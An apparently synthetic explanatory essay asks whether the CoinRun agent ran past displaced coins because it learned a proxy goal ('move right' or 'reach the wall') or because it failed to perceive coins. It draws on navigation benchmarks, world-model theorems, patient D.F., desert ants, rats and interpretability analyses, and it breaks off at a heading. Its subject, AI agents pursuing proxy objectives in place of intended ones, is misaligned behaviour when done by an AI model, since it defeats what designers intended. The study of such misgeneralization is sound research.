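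Blind navigation is possible when the goal is given as coordinates. The agent knows its own position and the goal's, so it can subtract one from the other to find the remaining distance and stop when that is close to zero. It doesn't have to recognize anything at the destination, which could be a bare patch of floor. If the instruction were "find a chair", the same agent could move through the house just as skilfully but would have no way of telling when it had reached one.

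The usual CoinRun training is more like the coordinate task than it seems, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy can go to a fixed location without identifying what is there.

The experiment with blind agents shows that a trained network can navigate unfamiliar buildings reliably without recognizing any objects, but it does not show how sighted agents navigate. Wijmans and colleagues also looked for floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras and found no convincing evidence of them, which suggests that those agents solve the task differently.

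### Searching for a named object

In object-goal navigation, the agent is given the name of a kind of object, such as "bed", and must find one in a home it has never seen and stop beside it. Failures are easier to diagnose here than in CoinRun because the assigned goal is a word in the agent's input, so researchers know what it was told to find. In most versions, the agent must also choose a "stop" action, which gives researchers a definite moment to check what it had registered.

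Many systems for this task are modular. An object detector labels objects in the camera image, the system stores the labels on a map, and a planner steers the robot. Designers typically write the rule that sends the robot to whatever the map labels as the target, so pursuing the target does not depend on training. These systems can still navigate competently to the wrong object.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, inspected 1,000 episodes by hand and found 120 failures. They attributed 68 of these to the detector, which most often mistook a bed for a sofa. An agent with this fault, sent to find a sofa, crosses an unfamiliar apartment without difficulty and ends up at a bed. It fails because of a wrong label, though the competence criterion would suggest that it had learned to seek beds. Trouble with movement was much rarer,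 with the agent trapped in a narrow space in only 17 episodes.

Wang and colleagues also varied the parts of the system separately. When the system used a simple rule to choose where to explore, replacing a general-purpose detector with one tuned to the kind of scenes used in the test raised success from 77.7% to 83.8%. Changing the type of network in a learned exploration policy raised success only from 83.7% to 83.8%.

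The question is harder to answer for an end-to-end policy, in which a single network turns images into actions and no separate part recognizes objects. In *Stopwatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such a policy from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. They trained it to imitate an expert program that explores each home until it finds the target, then tested it on 3,000 episodes, some with kinds of target object that had never been goals in training.

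The policy came within 25 centimetres of a spot with a clear view of the target in 76% of episodes, but it succeeded in only 52%. In the other 24% where it got that close, it either stopped somewhere else or ran out of time. Another navigation system, LightNav-0, was sent to find a flower vase. At step 40 it was close to the vase and had it in view, but it turned away and stopped 7.4 metres from the vase at step 280. This is very similar to the CoinRun agent running past the coin.

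Liu and colleagues then trained the same model again with an extra input, a line of text correctly stating which objects were in view and how far away the target was. The success rate rose to 89%, and the agent never stopped in the wrong place. They conclude that the first policy lacked "goal grounding", their term for determining whether the target is in view and how far away it is. The result fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the second policy had learned to act on the text, and the retraining may have changed what it pursued as well as what it perceived.

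A cleaner test in the same paper keeps the policy fixed. In the final system, one network writes the line of text from the images, and another uses both the text and the images to choose actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the predicted text with correct text, success rose from 69.6% to 91.6%. Correct distances accounted for 9.0 points of the rise and correct lists of objects for the other 13.0. The expert program succeeded in 96.1% of the same episodes. The acting network was identical in both conditions, so a difference in what it pursued cannot explain the gain. Perceptual errors therefore explain most of this system's failures. The test is weaker evidence about the end-to-end policy, which never learned to rely on such text.

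Results across objects support the same conclusion. The system did worst with small targets, but size mattered far less when the text was correct, so small objects were evidently hard to see rather than hard to reach. When Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to list the objects in view, success rose from 78.6% to 81.4%, with correct distances supplied in both cases and again no change to the acting network.

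An agent can learn to move well without learning to recognize its target because of how it is trained. The expert explores the same way whatever it is looking for, so every demonstration teaches a skill that carries over to new targets. But each demonstration contains only one stop, at the end, and only for the kinds of object used as targets in training. The full training set averages about 80 images per demonstration, so the agent gets far more evidence about how to move than about when to stop.

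Movement depends on walls, gaps and hazards, while finishing the task depends on the goal object. Training may teach an agent much more about these obstacles than about the object. Object-goal demonstrations provide only sparse training in recognizing the target, and an agent can complete the standard CoinRun levels without recognizing the coin at all.

### Counting the perceptual failures

Several groups have counted how often object-goal agents fail because of perception errors. Liu and colleagues give the most explicit rules for deciding this. They examined 703 failures of their final system and compared the perception network's output with what was actually in view. They checked the last image before the stop if the agent had stopped, and the whole period from its first approach if it had come near the target and then run out of time.

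| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a target that was not in view | 241 | 34% |
| Underestimated the distance to a visible target | 183 | 26% |
| Missed a target that was in view | 62 | 9% |
| Reported correctly, but the agent still failed | 90 | 13% |
| Never came near the target and ran out of time | 94 | 13% |
| Other | 33 | 5% |

Errors about whether the target was in view therefore caused 43% of the failures, and errors about its distance caused 26%. A goal explanation would best fit the 90 cases in which perception was right but the agent still failed. Some of those may be near misses, because the text gives distance only in broad bands. An agent 40 centimetres from the target could be correctly told that it was "less than 0.5 metres" away, stop, and still fail the 25-centimetre test.

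In *CovNav*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a modular system in which a language model estimates which objects are likely to be near the target. They attributed 45.5% to 52.3% of failures to perception, depending on the set of homes. They attributed another 28% to 35% to getting stuck or exploring in circles, and about a fifth to wrong guesses about where the target would be. They excluded some failures as "anomalous" and did not explain how they sorted the rest.

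A fourth approach tries to find the one error that decided the outcome. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that follow written directions through a home. At each step, they compared the agent's perception, memory, planning and decision-making outputs with the outputs it should have produced, then attributed each failure to a single capability. By their count, perception accounts for 26% to 31% of the failures they found, depending on the agent. They point out that not every such error makes the agent fail, so a perceptual mistake in a failed episode doesn't by itself show that perception caused the failure. As a check, they tried to repair failed cases with the expected outputs, and succeeded in 81% to 97% of them.

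These percentages cannot be compared directly, for several reasons:

- **The systems divide the work differently.** Liu and colleagues include misjudged distance under perception. Wang and colleagues have a separate category for map errors, some of which are also mistakes about where things are.
- **The tasks differ in difficulty.** Wu and colleagues used six common kinds of object and accepted a stop within 1 metre. Liu and colleagues used dozens of kinds and a limit of 25 centimetres.
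- **The samples differ.** Chen and colleagues generated instructions designed to expose failures, so their shares do not describe ordinary use.

Some apparent failures of perception or pursuit were scoring errors. Liu and colleagues found that the standard benchmark rejected valid stops, for example at a couch that the annotators had called a sofa. Other target objects had no annotation or the wrong one, and a manual audit removed 23% of the episodes for such errors. The expert program succeeded 72% of the time under the benchmark's official rules and 96% of the time under the corrected rules on the audited episodes.

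Despite these differences, perception was the largest class of failure in all three counts that used ordinary test episodes. Perceptual failure could therefore realistically be why other agents that move well end up in the wrong place. We can't infer from this how likely that explanation is for CoinRun, because designers built or trained all these systems to pursue the object named in the instruction.

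### Does competence require a model of the world?

Some theorems show that a competent agent must know its environment, but they require a broader kind of competence than running to the end of a level. The blind agents and the edited CoinRun network therefore don't necessarily contradict them.

The best-known result is from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, and the goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the policy can recover an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

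|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof makes the agent choose between two goals. One is to take action a first and then have a certain transition occur at most k times in a series of attempts. The other is to take action b first and then have it occur more than k times. The agent needs to satisfy only one of them, so its first action shows which it treats as more likely. An observer can vary k to find where the choice switches, and so estimate the transition's probability. If that probability is 0.5 and the agent performs perfectly on goals with 51 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1.

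The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that follows a deterministic policy and always observes the full state. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Even a broadly competent agent may be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, then with the same 51 sub-goals the permitted error is about 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

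A standard CoinRun agent does not meet these conditions. It takes no goal as input and is trained to achieve a single outcome, so we cannot infer from its success how it would handle a wide range of goals. The assumption of full observation matters even more here, because an agent that observes the full state already has the coin's position and does not need to find it among the pixels. The theorem therefore assumes recognition rather than deriving it from competence. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it observed only part of the environment. They add that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it.

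In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes the assumptions of full observation and determinism, provided that δ is below one half. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The bets make this possible because the agent has to know which one is more likely to succeed, but after its first action it can move at random until the required events occur. As Cifuentes notes, it can "achieve a goal without knowing it". If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying world.

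A world model in this sense consists of facts about how the environment changes. It does not include the ability to recognize what is in front of the agent, so a policy could encode exactly what happens when the character touches a coin and still be unable to find a coin in an image.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that perform well on average over a range of tasks. Such agents must have a world model and, when they see only part of their environment, memory that tracks what they cannot currently observe. The blind agents fit this description, since they failed without memory. But what an agent must know to perform well depends on the tasks, and no level in the standard CoinRun training separates the coin from the far end.

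Moving the coin also changes the environment rather than the goal, so the main theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover it. They contrast their result with an earlier theorem, in which Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They argue that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. A CoinRun agent that runs past the displaced coin has failed to adapt, so the earlier theorem gives no reason to think it has learned a causal model.

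Broader competence would be better evidence. An agent that could reliably touch, avoid, or fetch the coin on request, wherever it lay, would have to distinguish coins from their surroundings.

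## Do people and animals move skilfully when recognition fails?

People and animals can move skilfully while failing to recognize something in front of them, or while being wrong about where it is. The evidence comes from desert ants, rats and patients with brain damage. In these cases, unlike in CoinRun, the goal is seldom in doubt. A patient can say what she is trying to pick up, and an ant carrying food is heading for its nest.

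### A patient who could post a card but not report the slot's angle

In 1988, fumes from a badly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call D.F. The lack of oxygen damaged her brain and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she could no longer recognize common objects, or even her husband, by sight, but she still saw colours and textures fairly well.

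In one test, researchers placed an upright disc in front of D.F. and turned it to set its large slot at different angles. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the true one. But she could easily put her hand or a card through the slot, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, found the same contrast using a single hand-held plaque for both tasks. D.F. could not turn the plaque to match the slot while her arm stayed still, but she posted it through the slot accurately.

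D.F. showed a similar split with rectangular blocks that differed in width and length but not in surface area, weight, colour or texture. She did no better than chance when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she reached out to pick the block up, the gap between finger and thumb widened in proportion to its width.

D.F.'s actions were not quite normal. Whitwell and colleagues report that she posted the card slightly but significantly less well than 20 healthy people of her age. Her grip followed the width of the blocks a little less closely than other people's did. But the gap between her actions and her perceptual reports was far larger than anyone else's.

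D.F. could also find her way through cluttered spaces, according to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*. But her failure to recognize objects affected where she grasped them. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* describes her as good at grasping objects but poor at choosing the part she would need to hold to use them, such as the handle of a hammer. If she reached smoothly and accurately for the wrong end of a hammer, an observer would be mistaken to conclude that she did not want to use it.

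### One visual system or two?

In *One brain*, Goodale and Milner (2006) explain D.F.'s abilities by dividing vision into two systems. The ventral stream runs from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe and supports recognition and visual experience. The dorsal stream runs from the same area to the parietal lobe and guides movements as they happen. Brain scans showed severe damage to the part of D.F.'s ventral stream that normally responds to objects. When she grasped things in the scanner, the front part of her dorsal stream was active, as it is in healthy people.

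Patients with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, have roughly the opposite problem. Many can say what an object looks like and where it is, but they reach for it inaccurately and don't adjust their hand to its size.

Goodale and Milner also describe a split between seeing and acting in people without brain damage. The inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that sticks out towards the viewer, even to people who know it is hollow. When people were asked to flick a small target off the mask, they saw the illusion but reached to the target's true position.

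Other researchers doubt that D.F.'s case shows two separate systems. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, pointed out that the grasping task gives her information that the estimating task does not. Each time she picks up a block, she feels how wide it is, and she could use this to correct for her poor sight. When Schenk used a mirror to make an object appear where there was nothing to touch, D.F.'s grip no longer matched the object's width.

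Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for an object that isn't there turns grasping into pantomime, which relies on the perception D.F. lacks. They repeated the mirror experiment with a real object behind the mirror. Its width stayed the same while the width of the object D.F. saw varied. She therefore couldn't learn the visible object's width by touch, but her grip still varied with it. They also let her pick up each block just after she estimated its width, and her estimates did not improve. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* adds an earlier experiment in which she reached beside a visible object and touched only the table, and her grip was again normal.

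The experiment with the constant object is good evidence that D.F. was not getting the width from touch. Touch may still play a smaller role, since her grip seems to depend on some contact at the end of the reach. But Schenk's experiment concerned the size of her grip, so it does not explain how she turned the card.

Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, propose that a person can post a card through a slot at the right angle without judging the angle, by steering the card's edges clear of the slot's edges. They tested this using the oblique effect, the tendency of healthy people to judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. If posting depends on seeing the slot's angle, people should make larger errors with slanted slots.

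In the first experiment, 20 healthy people either matched a card to the angle of a slot or posted it through the slot. The slot was vertical, horizontal, or tilted by 22.5 or 45 degrees. The oblique effect appeared in matching but not in posting, where errors seemed to depend on how far the hand had to turn. The theory of two visual systems could explain this difference if the system for action is free of the oblique effect. But according to the same theory, actions performed from memory depend on the system for perception, so the effect should appear in posting after a delay. In a further experiment, 18 people waited one second without sight of the slot before they moved, and the effect still did not appear in posting.

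The experiments tested healthy people, so they do not directly show how D.F. posts a card. If she uses the same method, she needs to judge only the distances between the edges, and her success is not evidence that she processes the slot's angle. It may be possible to post a card without seeing the slot's angle, just as it may be possible to collect a coin without seeing the coin, even though both tasks seem to require seeing these things.

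D.F. is also an imperfect test of the theory because her brain damage isn't confined to the ventral stream. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* describes a small area of damage in her left parietal lobe and thinning of the parietal cortex on both sides. Both sides of the dispute accept that she can post the card while being unable to report the slot's angle, but they disagree about why she can post it.

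### A blind man in an obstacle course

Patient T.N. was 52 when two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. In *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, researchers tested his sight with small white circles at 64 positions on a screen, and he did not report seeing any of them. He walks with a stick and needs another person to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*.

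De Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, placed barriers along a corridor and filmed T.N. walking its length. He skilfully walked around them. Scientific American's *Blind man "sees," cruising through obstacle course without a hitch* describes the barriers as boxes, chairs and other objects, and reports that he did not stumble or hit any of them. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that pathways outside the visual cortex can support complex spatial skills without awareness, although they could not tell which pathway T.N. used.

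Neurologists call the ability to respond to things one cannot consciously see blindsight, and it can extend to grasping. Whitwell and colleagues describe a young woman with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side who adjusted her hand to the width of objects she could not consciously see.

If sight guided T.N.'s walk, as de Gelder and colleagues believe, his brain must have detected the barriers and roughly located them. He was not aware of them, and he probably could not identify them. *Audiovisual Association Learning in the Absence of Primary Visual Cortex* reports that he could not perceive colour, movement or the shape of objects by sight, though he could distinguish facial expressions better than chance. He could presumably steer around a chair without knowing it was a chair. If someone had asked him to stop at the chair, his skill at avoiding things might not have helped.

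The case shows only what one man could do in one corridor, so it doesn't establish that blindsight can replace ordinary sight in daily life. T.N. continued to use a stick, which suggests that his blindsight could not.

### Ants that search for a nest that is not there

Desert ants can run skilfully to the wrong place because they misjudge where they are. *Cataglyphis fortis*, which lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, forages alone, often over several hundred metres. It finds its way home by path integration, keeping a running record of its direction and distance from the nest. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, the ant gets its direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and its distance from its steps and the movement of the ground across its view.

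Suppose that the outward journey consists of stretches with lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, in compass directions θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The route home is then the vector

h = −(Σ lᵢ cos θᵢ, Σ lᵢ sin θᵢ)

An ant can return from food to its nest by following a stored estimate of the nest's distance and direction, which it updates as it walks. If an experimenter first carries the ant away from the food, the estimate stays the same because the ant takes no steps. The ant then runs the distance and direction that would have led it home from the food, and ends up exactly as far from the nest as it was carried.

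Real ants do much the same. Collett (1999) describes ants that had learned to find food at the end of a 15-metre channel. When researchers moved them from the food to a test ground, they ran home parallel to the channel, as if they had not been moved. How far displaced ants run depends on the species and the conditions. *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* (Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng, 2017) reports that some cover only part of the distance before they begin to search, and that the Australian ant *Melophorus bagoti* covers less of it when the surroundings look less like those of its nest.

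An ant that does not find its nest at the end of its run home starts to search. It walks in loops of growing size, each in a new direction, and keeps returning to where it began. Researchers who recorded these searches in 1981 found that an ant could walk more than a kilometre in an hour without slowing down, and that the search stayed centred on its starting point.

The search is good evidence that the ant still wants its nest. An ant whose goal was to run 15 metres in a certain direction would have no reason to keep looking. Following the original route is also sensible, since it is the ant's best guess given what it knows. *Novel landmark guided routes in ants* argues that an ant can't tell how far or in which direction something has moved it, and that accidental displacements are likely to be shorter than the journey home.

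Ants that nobody has moved also need the search. As Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002) explain, path integration only brings an ant near its starting point, and on a salt pan without landmarks the ant relies on the search to get the rest of the way.

Recognizing the nest is a separate task from running towards it. According to *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, an ant near the nest finds the entrance by sight and by following the carbon dioxide rising from it. The agents that crossed virtual houses without vision also travelled by coordinates, but they had nothing to recognize when they arrived.

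The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect because the CoinRun agent had the coin in its image as it ran past, whereas a displaced ant is usually too far from its real nest to see it.

### Rats in the wrong corner

Rats can search in the wrong place even when visible marks could correct them. In 1986, the psychologist Ken Cheng published experiments with rats in a rectangular enclosure. *Reorienting in Virtual 3D Environments* describes one in which the food was always in the same corner, and each corner had a visibly different panel and its own smell. The rats were disoriented, so they had to use the enclosure to work out which way they were facing. After long training they learned to search in the correct corner, but they also kept searching in the diagonally opposite one.

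Those two corners have the same shape. A rat facing into either one has, for example, a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, while in the other two corners the walls are reversed. A rat that used only the shape of the enclosure could narrow four corners down to two, but would have to guess between them. The rats could have used the panels and smells to tell those two corners apart.

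In related experiments, rats used the shape of the enclosure to return to a food source and ignored the panels and smells, according to *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*. Cheng proposed that rats have a "geometric module", a part of the mind that works out direction from shape alone. Later, in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, Cheng describes a basic record that contains only the broad shape of the space, so the rat has to look up other features in a separate store.

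Later research found that animals and children can learn to use distinctive marks to find the right corner, but often only marks right beside the goal. When researchers removed those marks, the animals no longer preferred the correct corner. *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* reports that young children made the same error as rats in early studies, while adults used both shape and marks. Cheng and Newcombe conclude in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* that mammals make the error systematically, but only in some circumstances. Researchers still disagree about whether a separate module exists, partly because they have not agreed on what would count as evidence of one.

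Whatever the mechanism, the rats' partial success shows that they could tell the corners apart. Their errors show that they did not always use this ability to work out where the food was. Evidence that an animal can distinguish two marks therefore does not show that it uses them to find its goal. Similarly, being able to decode information from a network does not show that the network uses it.

### How observers know the goal

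In each case, observers have evidence about the goal from outside the failed run. The rat was searching for food, the ant goes into its nest when nobody moves it, and D.F. can say what she is trying to do. So nobody concludes that the rat wanted an empty corner or that the ant had come to prefer a patch of bare ground. These cases refute any general rule that a skilled mover in the wrong place must have the wrong goal.

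There is less independent evidence about the CoinRun agent than about people and animals, because its training record fits either goal and it cannot report what it was looking for. The human and animal cases are a reason to take the perceptual explanation seriously, but they do not show how likely it is for a particular network.

The biological cases also depend on how brains are organized. Goodale and Milner note that the eye sends signals to at least ten areas of the brain, including the pretectum, which helps guide animals around obstacles. Damage to one route can leave another working. A typical CoinRun network passes the whole image through a single series of layers, with no separate route for movement. Training may still produce parts that can fail separately. It did in the network that researchers partly blinded to buzzsaws, but they had to damage that network deliberately.

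D.F. also lost an ability she had used for 34 years. A CoinRun agent may never have learned to recognize coins, which would not require damage or separate pathways.

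## Did the CoinRun agent see the coin it ran past?

Nobody knows whether the CoinRun agent recognized the coins it ran past, although researchers have watched such networks play and looked inside them. At least one network that ran past displaced coins had a part that responded to coins in ordinary levels. It is unclear whether that part still responded when the coin was displaced, or whether the rest of the network used the response.

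### How often the agent misses

When the agent reaches the end of a level without the coin, it does not go back. In the *coinrun videos* published with the replication by Shah and colleagues, it dodges the hazards, gets to the end and stays there until time runs out. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent with the coin visible behind it, jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

This looks more like indifference than running past the coin at full speed does, because the agent has plenty of time to turn round. But CoinRun keeps the character at the centre of the image, and in training the coin was always ahead of it, so no training image had a coin in the left half. An image with a coin behind the agent therefore differs even more from the training images than one with a coin ahead of it in mid-level.

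The agent also runs into many displaced coins. The one trained by Armstrong and colleagues collected 3.6 percentage points more of them than the baseline that ignored the image. With 50,000 levels, chance would rarely shift the agent's figure by more than half a point, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. But the agent could plausibly have collected more coins because it was better at surviving.

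A fairer comparison would keep the agent's skill the same and change only whether it can see the coin. Langosco and colleagues included an "invisible coin" baseline, which measures how often an agent misses a coin it cannot see. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than this baseline.

If the same trained agent played both versions of the same levels, only the coin's pixels could explain a reliable gap. The pixels would have to affect the agent's actions in a way that made it more likely to touch the coin, so the agent could not be completely blind to displaced coins. This would not show that it recognized them as coins, since it might have jumped towards them as it would towards a box or a ledge. If a different agent was used for the baseline, the gap could again come from differences in skill or route.

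The two studies' baselines are not interchangeable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from the earlier paper's, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed it had used a different baseline.

### Why a few displaced coins in training help so much

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, already included the experiment with displaced coins in training. Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested every agent with the coin always in a random place. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read the plot as showing that random placement 2% of the time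 was enough to cut these failures to a third.

So few levels make a surprisingly large difference. If the figures from Armstrong and colleagues apply, an agent that only goes right would still collect more than half of the displaced coins by accident. With 2% of coins displaced, it would lose reward in fewer than 1 level in 100. But training involves many thousands of levels, and in the few where going right misses the coin, collecting it is worth the full 10 points.

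Rewarding the agent for collecting a displaced coin strengthens whatever helped it do so, whether that is better perception or a stronger tendency to move towards coins. The improvement therefore does not show that the agent could already see coins and only had to learn to pursue them.

The agents in this experiment were also separate networks, each trained from scratch on its own mixture of levels. The 2% agent's success therefore shows what a network can learn from its mixture, but not what the 0% agent had learned.

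Further training of an existing agent is more informative. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm called ACE, which took images from 50 test levels and proposed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the second, they trained the agent on it for 100,000 time steps, compared with the 200 million used to train their standard agent. The further-trained agent collected 71.7% of displaced coins.

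Shah and colleagues define a capability as something that quick tuning can bring out. By that definition, the result is evidence that the agent could find displaced coins before the extra training. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of them afterwards, and 100,000 steps may be enough to improve a network's perception as well as redirect its behaviour. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to examine.

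In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere at test. It could recognize near the beginning whatever it had learned to recognize near the end. Recognition in a CoinRun network therefore need not be tied to one part of the level, provided that training rewards distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

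### The critic values the wall

The networks in these experiments have two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the critic does not choose actions during play.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

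This is good evidence about the critic's proxy. In training, the coin and the end wall always came into view together, so the critic could have learned to raise its estimate in response to either. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end appears. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall alone. All three give the same estimate in ordinary levels. When the coin and the wall are apart, the estimates suggest that nearly all of the increase comes from the wall, or from something else about the end of the level.

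The result is much weaker evidence about whether the network detects the coin. A network can detect a coin without using it in the estimate. A coin might also raise the estimate in some images and lower it in others, and these effects can cancel out in an average.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly small changes to each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out most, but the coin occasionally did too, in both training and test levels. They conclude that the coin might be "somewhat important" to the estimate. If so, some information from the coin's pixels reaches the network's output, at least in some images. The maps cannot show whether the network identifies those pixels as a coin, because a patch of yellow scenery could influence the estimate in the same way.

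### The actor runs through the wall

To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training.

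The actor's proxy is therefore better described as "move right" than as "reach the wall". A policy that moves right needs no destination, so recognizing a coin would help it even less than it would help a policy that heads for the end of the level.

The result also weighs against one version of the perceptual explanation, in which the agent seeks the coin but wrongly locates it beside the wall. Such an agent would have some reason to stop or search there, as a displaced ant searches where its nest ought to be, but the CoinRun agent did neither. This isn't conclusive, because the agent had never been able to pass the wall in training, and a network without memory may be poor at searching. Still, going right is a more natural description of the behaviour than seeking the coin in the wrong place.

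The actor and the critic share the convolutional layers that process the image, and each then has its own further layers. Since the critic's estimate peaks at the wall, the shared layers must carry some information about the wall or its surroundings. The actor receives the same layers' output, yet the agent runs straight through. The network can evidently encode something without using it to choose a direction.

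The same could be true of the coin, which makes the goal explanation more plausible. The actor and critic respond differently to the wall, so they might also respond differently to the coin. The critic's lack of response to the coin is therefore weak evidence about the actor.

### A coin detector that changes with the surroundings

Better evidence on coin detection comes from the 2020 network that researchers partly blinded to buzzsaws. In ordinary levels, its coin-detecting direction raised the critic's value estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco put this published network into levels with displaced coins, it behaved like their own agents, running to the end unless it happened to hit the coin on the way.

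The network had learned to respond to coins, but it still ran past displaced ones. This rules out a simple version of the perceptual explanation, at least for that network. An agent that detects coins in ordinary levels won't necessarily pursue them everywhere.

The detector may have worked less well on displaced coins, though. The 2020 analysis had found one feature that clearly picked out coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with coins in random places, several features included many coins, but some mixed them with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None appeared to detect coins independently of their surroundings.

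jbkjr and Langosco call these results "somewhat inconclusive". They think the network is sensitive to the coin in some way, but could not tell exactly how. When they followed the critic's estimate through a single episode, it seemed plausible to them that it reacted to the coin, though the reaction to the approaching wall was far stronger.

Training could plausibly have produced a coin detector that depends on the coin's surroundings. Every coin the network had seen was near the end wall, so yellow pixels near a wall would have identified coins as reliably as the coin's own shape. In an ordinary level, the network briefly mistook a background shape next to a wall for a coin, which fits this idea, though a single mistake is weak evidence.

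### Weaker response or less weight?

Hilton, who had worked on the 2020 network, raised several problems with this analysis in comments on the post. The most important concerns the difference between how strongly a network responds to a coin and how much that response matters.

The method used in 2020 measures a feature's contribution to the critic's estimate. Let a be the activity of the layer, a_k the activity of one channel, and F the remaining layers, which turn that activity into the estimate. The contribution of channel k is

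a_k · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_k (αa) dα

The first factor is how strongly the channel responds. The second is how much the estimate changes with that channel, averaged as the whole layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. A contribution can be small because either factor is small, as in these invented numbers.

| Situation | Response to the coin | Effect per unit of response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
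| Coin beside the wall | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Displaced coin, weaker response | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Displaced coin, less weight later | 10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Displaced coin, some of both | 5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

jbkjr and Langosco found that the coin generally no longer made a positive contribution in the test levels. That finding alone does not distinguish the last three rows. Hilton's guess of a mixture corresponds to the last one.

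The effect per unit can change even though the network's weights stay the same. Later layers combine activity from different parts of the image, and they may use the coin signal only when there is a wall nearby. They also have separate weights for different positions. No coin appeared in the left half of the image during training, so the weights for those positions were never trained on a coin signal.

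A weaker early response to the coin would support the perceptual explanation, because it would mean the network detects the coin less well. Less weight in the later layers is harder to interpret. Those layers might fail to identify or locate the coin, which is still a perceptual fault, or they might identify it without that affecting the critic's estimate. The method traces contributions to the critic, so it would have to be repeated for the actor before it could explain why the agent runs past the coin.

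Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the test levels twice, once to choose the most important features and once to measure their contributions. A coin feature with a reduced contribution might therefore not be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring those same features in the test levels. This would show whether the original coin detector had stopped contributing or had merely dropped out of the selection.

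The example images used to label features can mislead too. They show the images that a feature responds to most strongly, so a feature that gives only a little weight to coins may still have coins in most of its examples. A feature labeled "coins and buzzsaws" might therefore respond mainly to buzzsaws, and even the feature that appears to respond only to coins might respond to other things.

Finally, the test changed more than the position of the coin. The 2020 network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the character's speed as two shaded squares in the top left of the image. The test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them. The network had no memory, so it relied on the squares to determine speed. The coin feature responded strongly to the square that showed the character moving right at full speed. The missing squares may account for some of the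 differences between ordinary and test levels.

These problems are compatible with Hilton's view that the agent is best described as heading for the end of the level. That description summarizes the agent's behavior, so it would hold whether the network responded to displaced coins weakly, strongly or not at all.

### A later test with a second network

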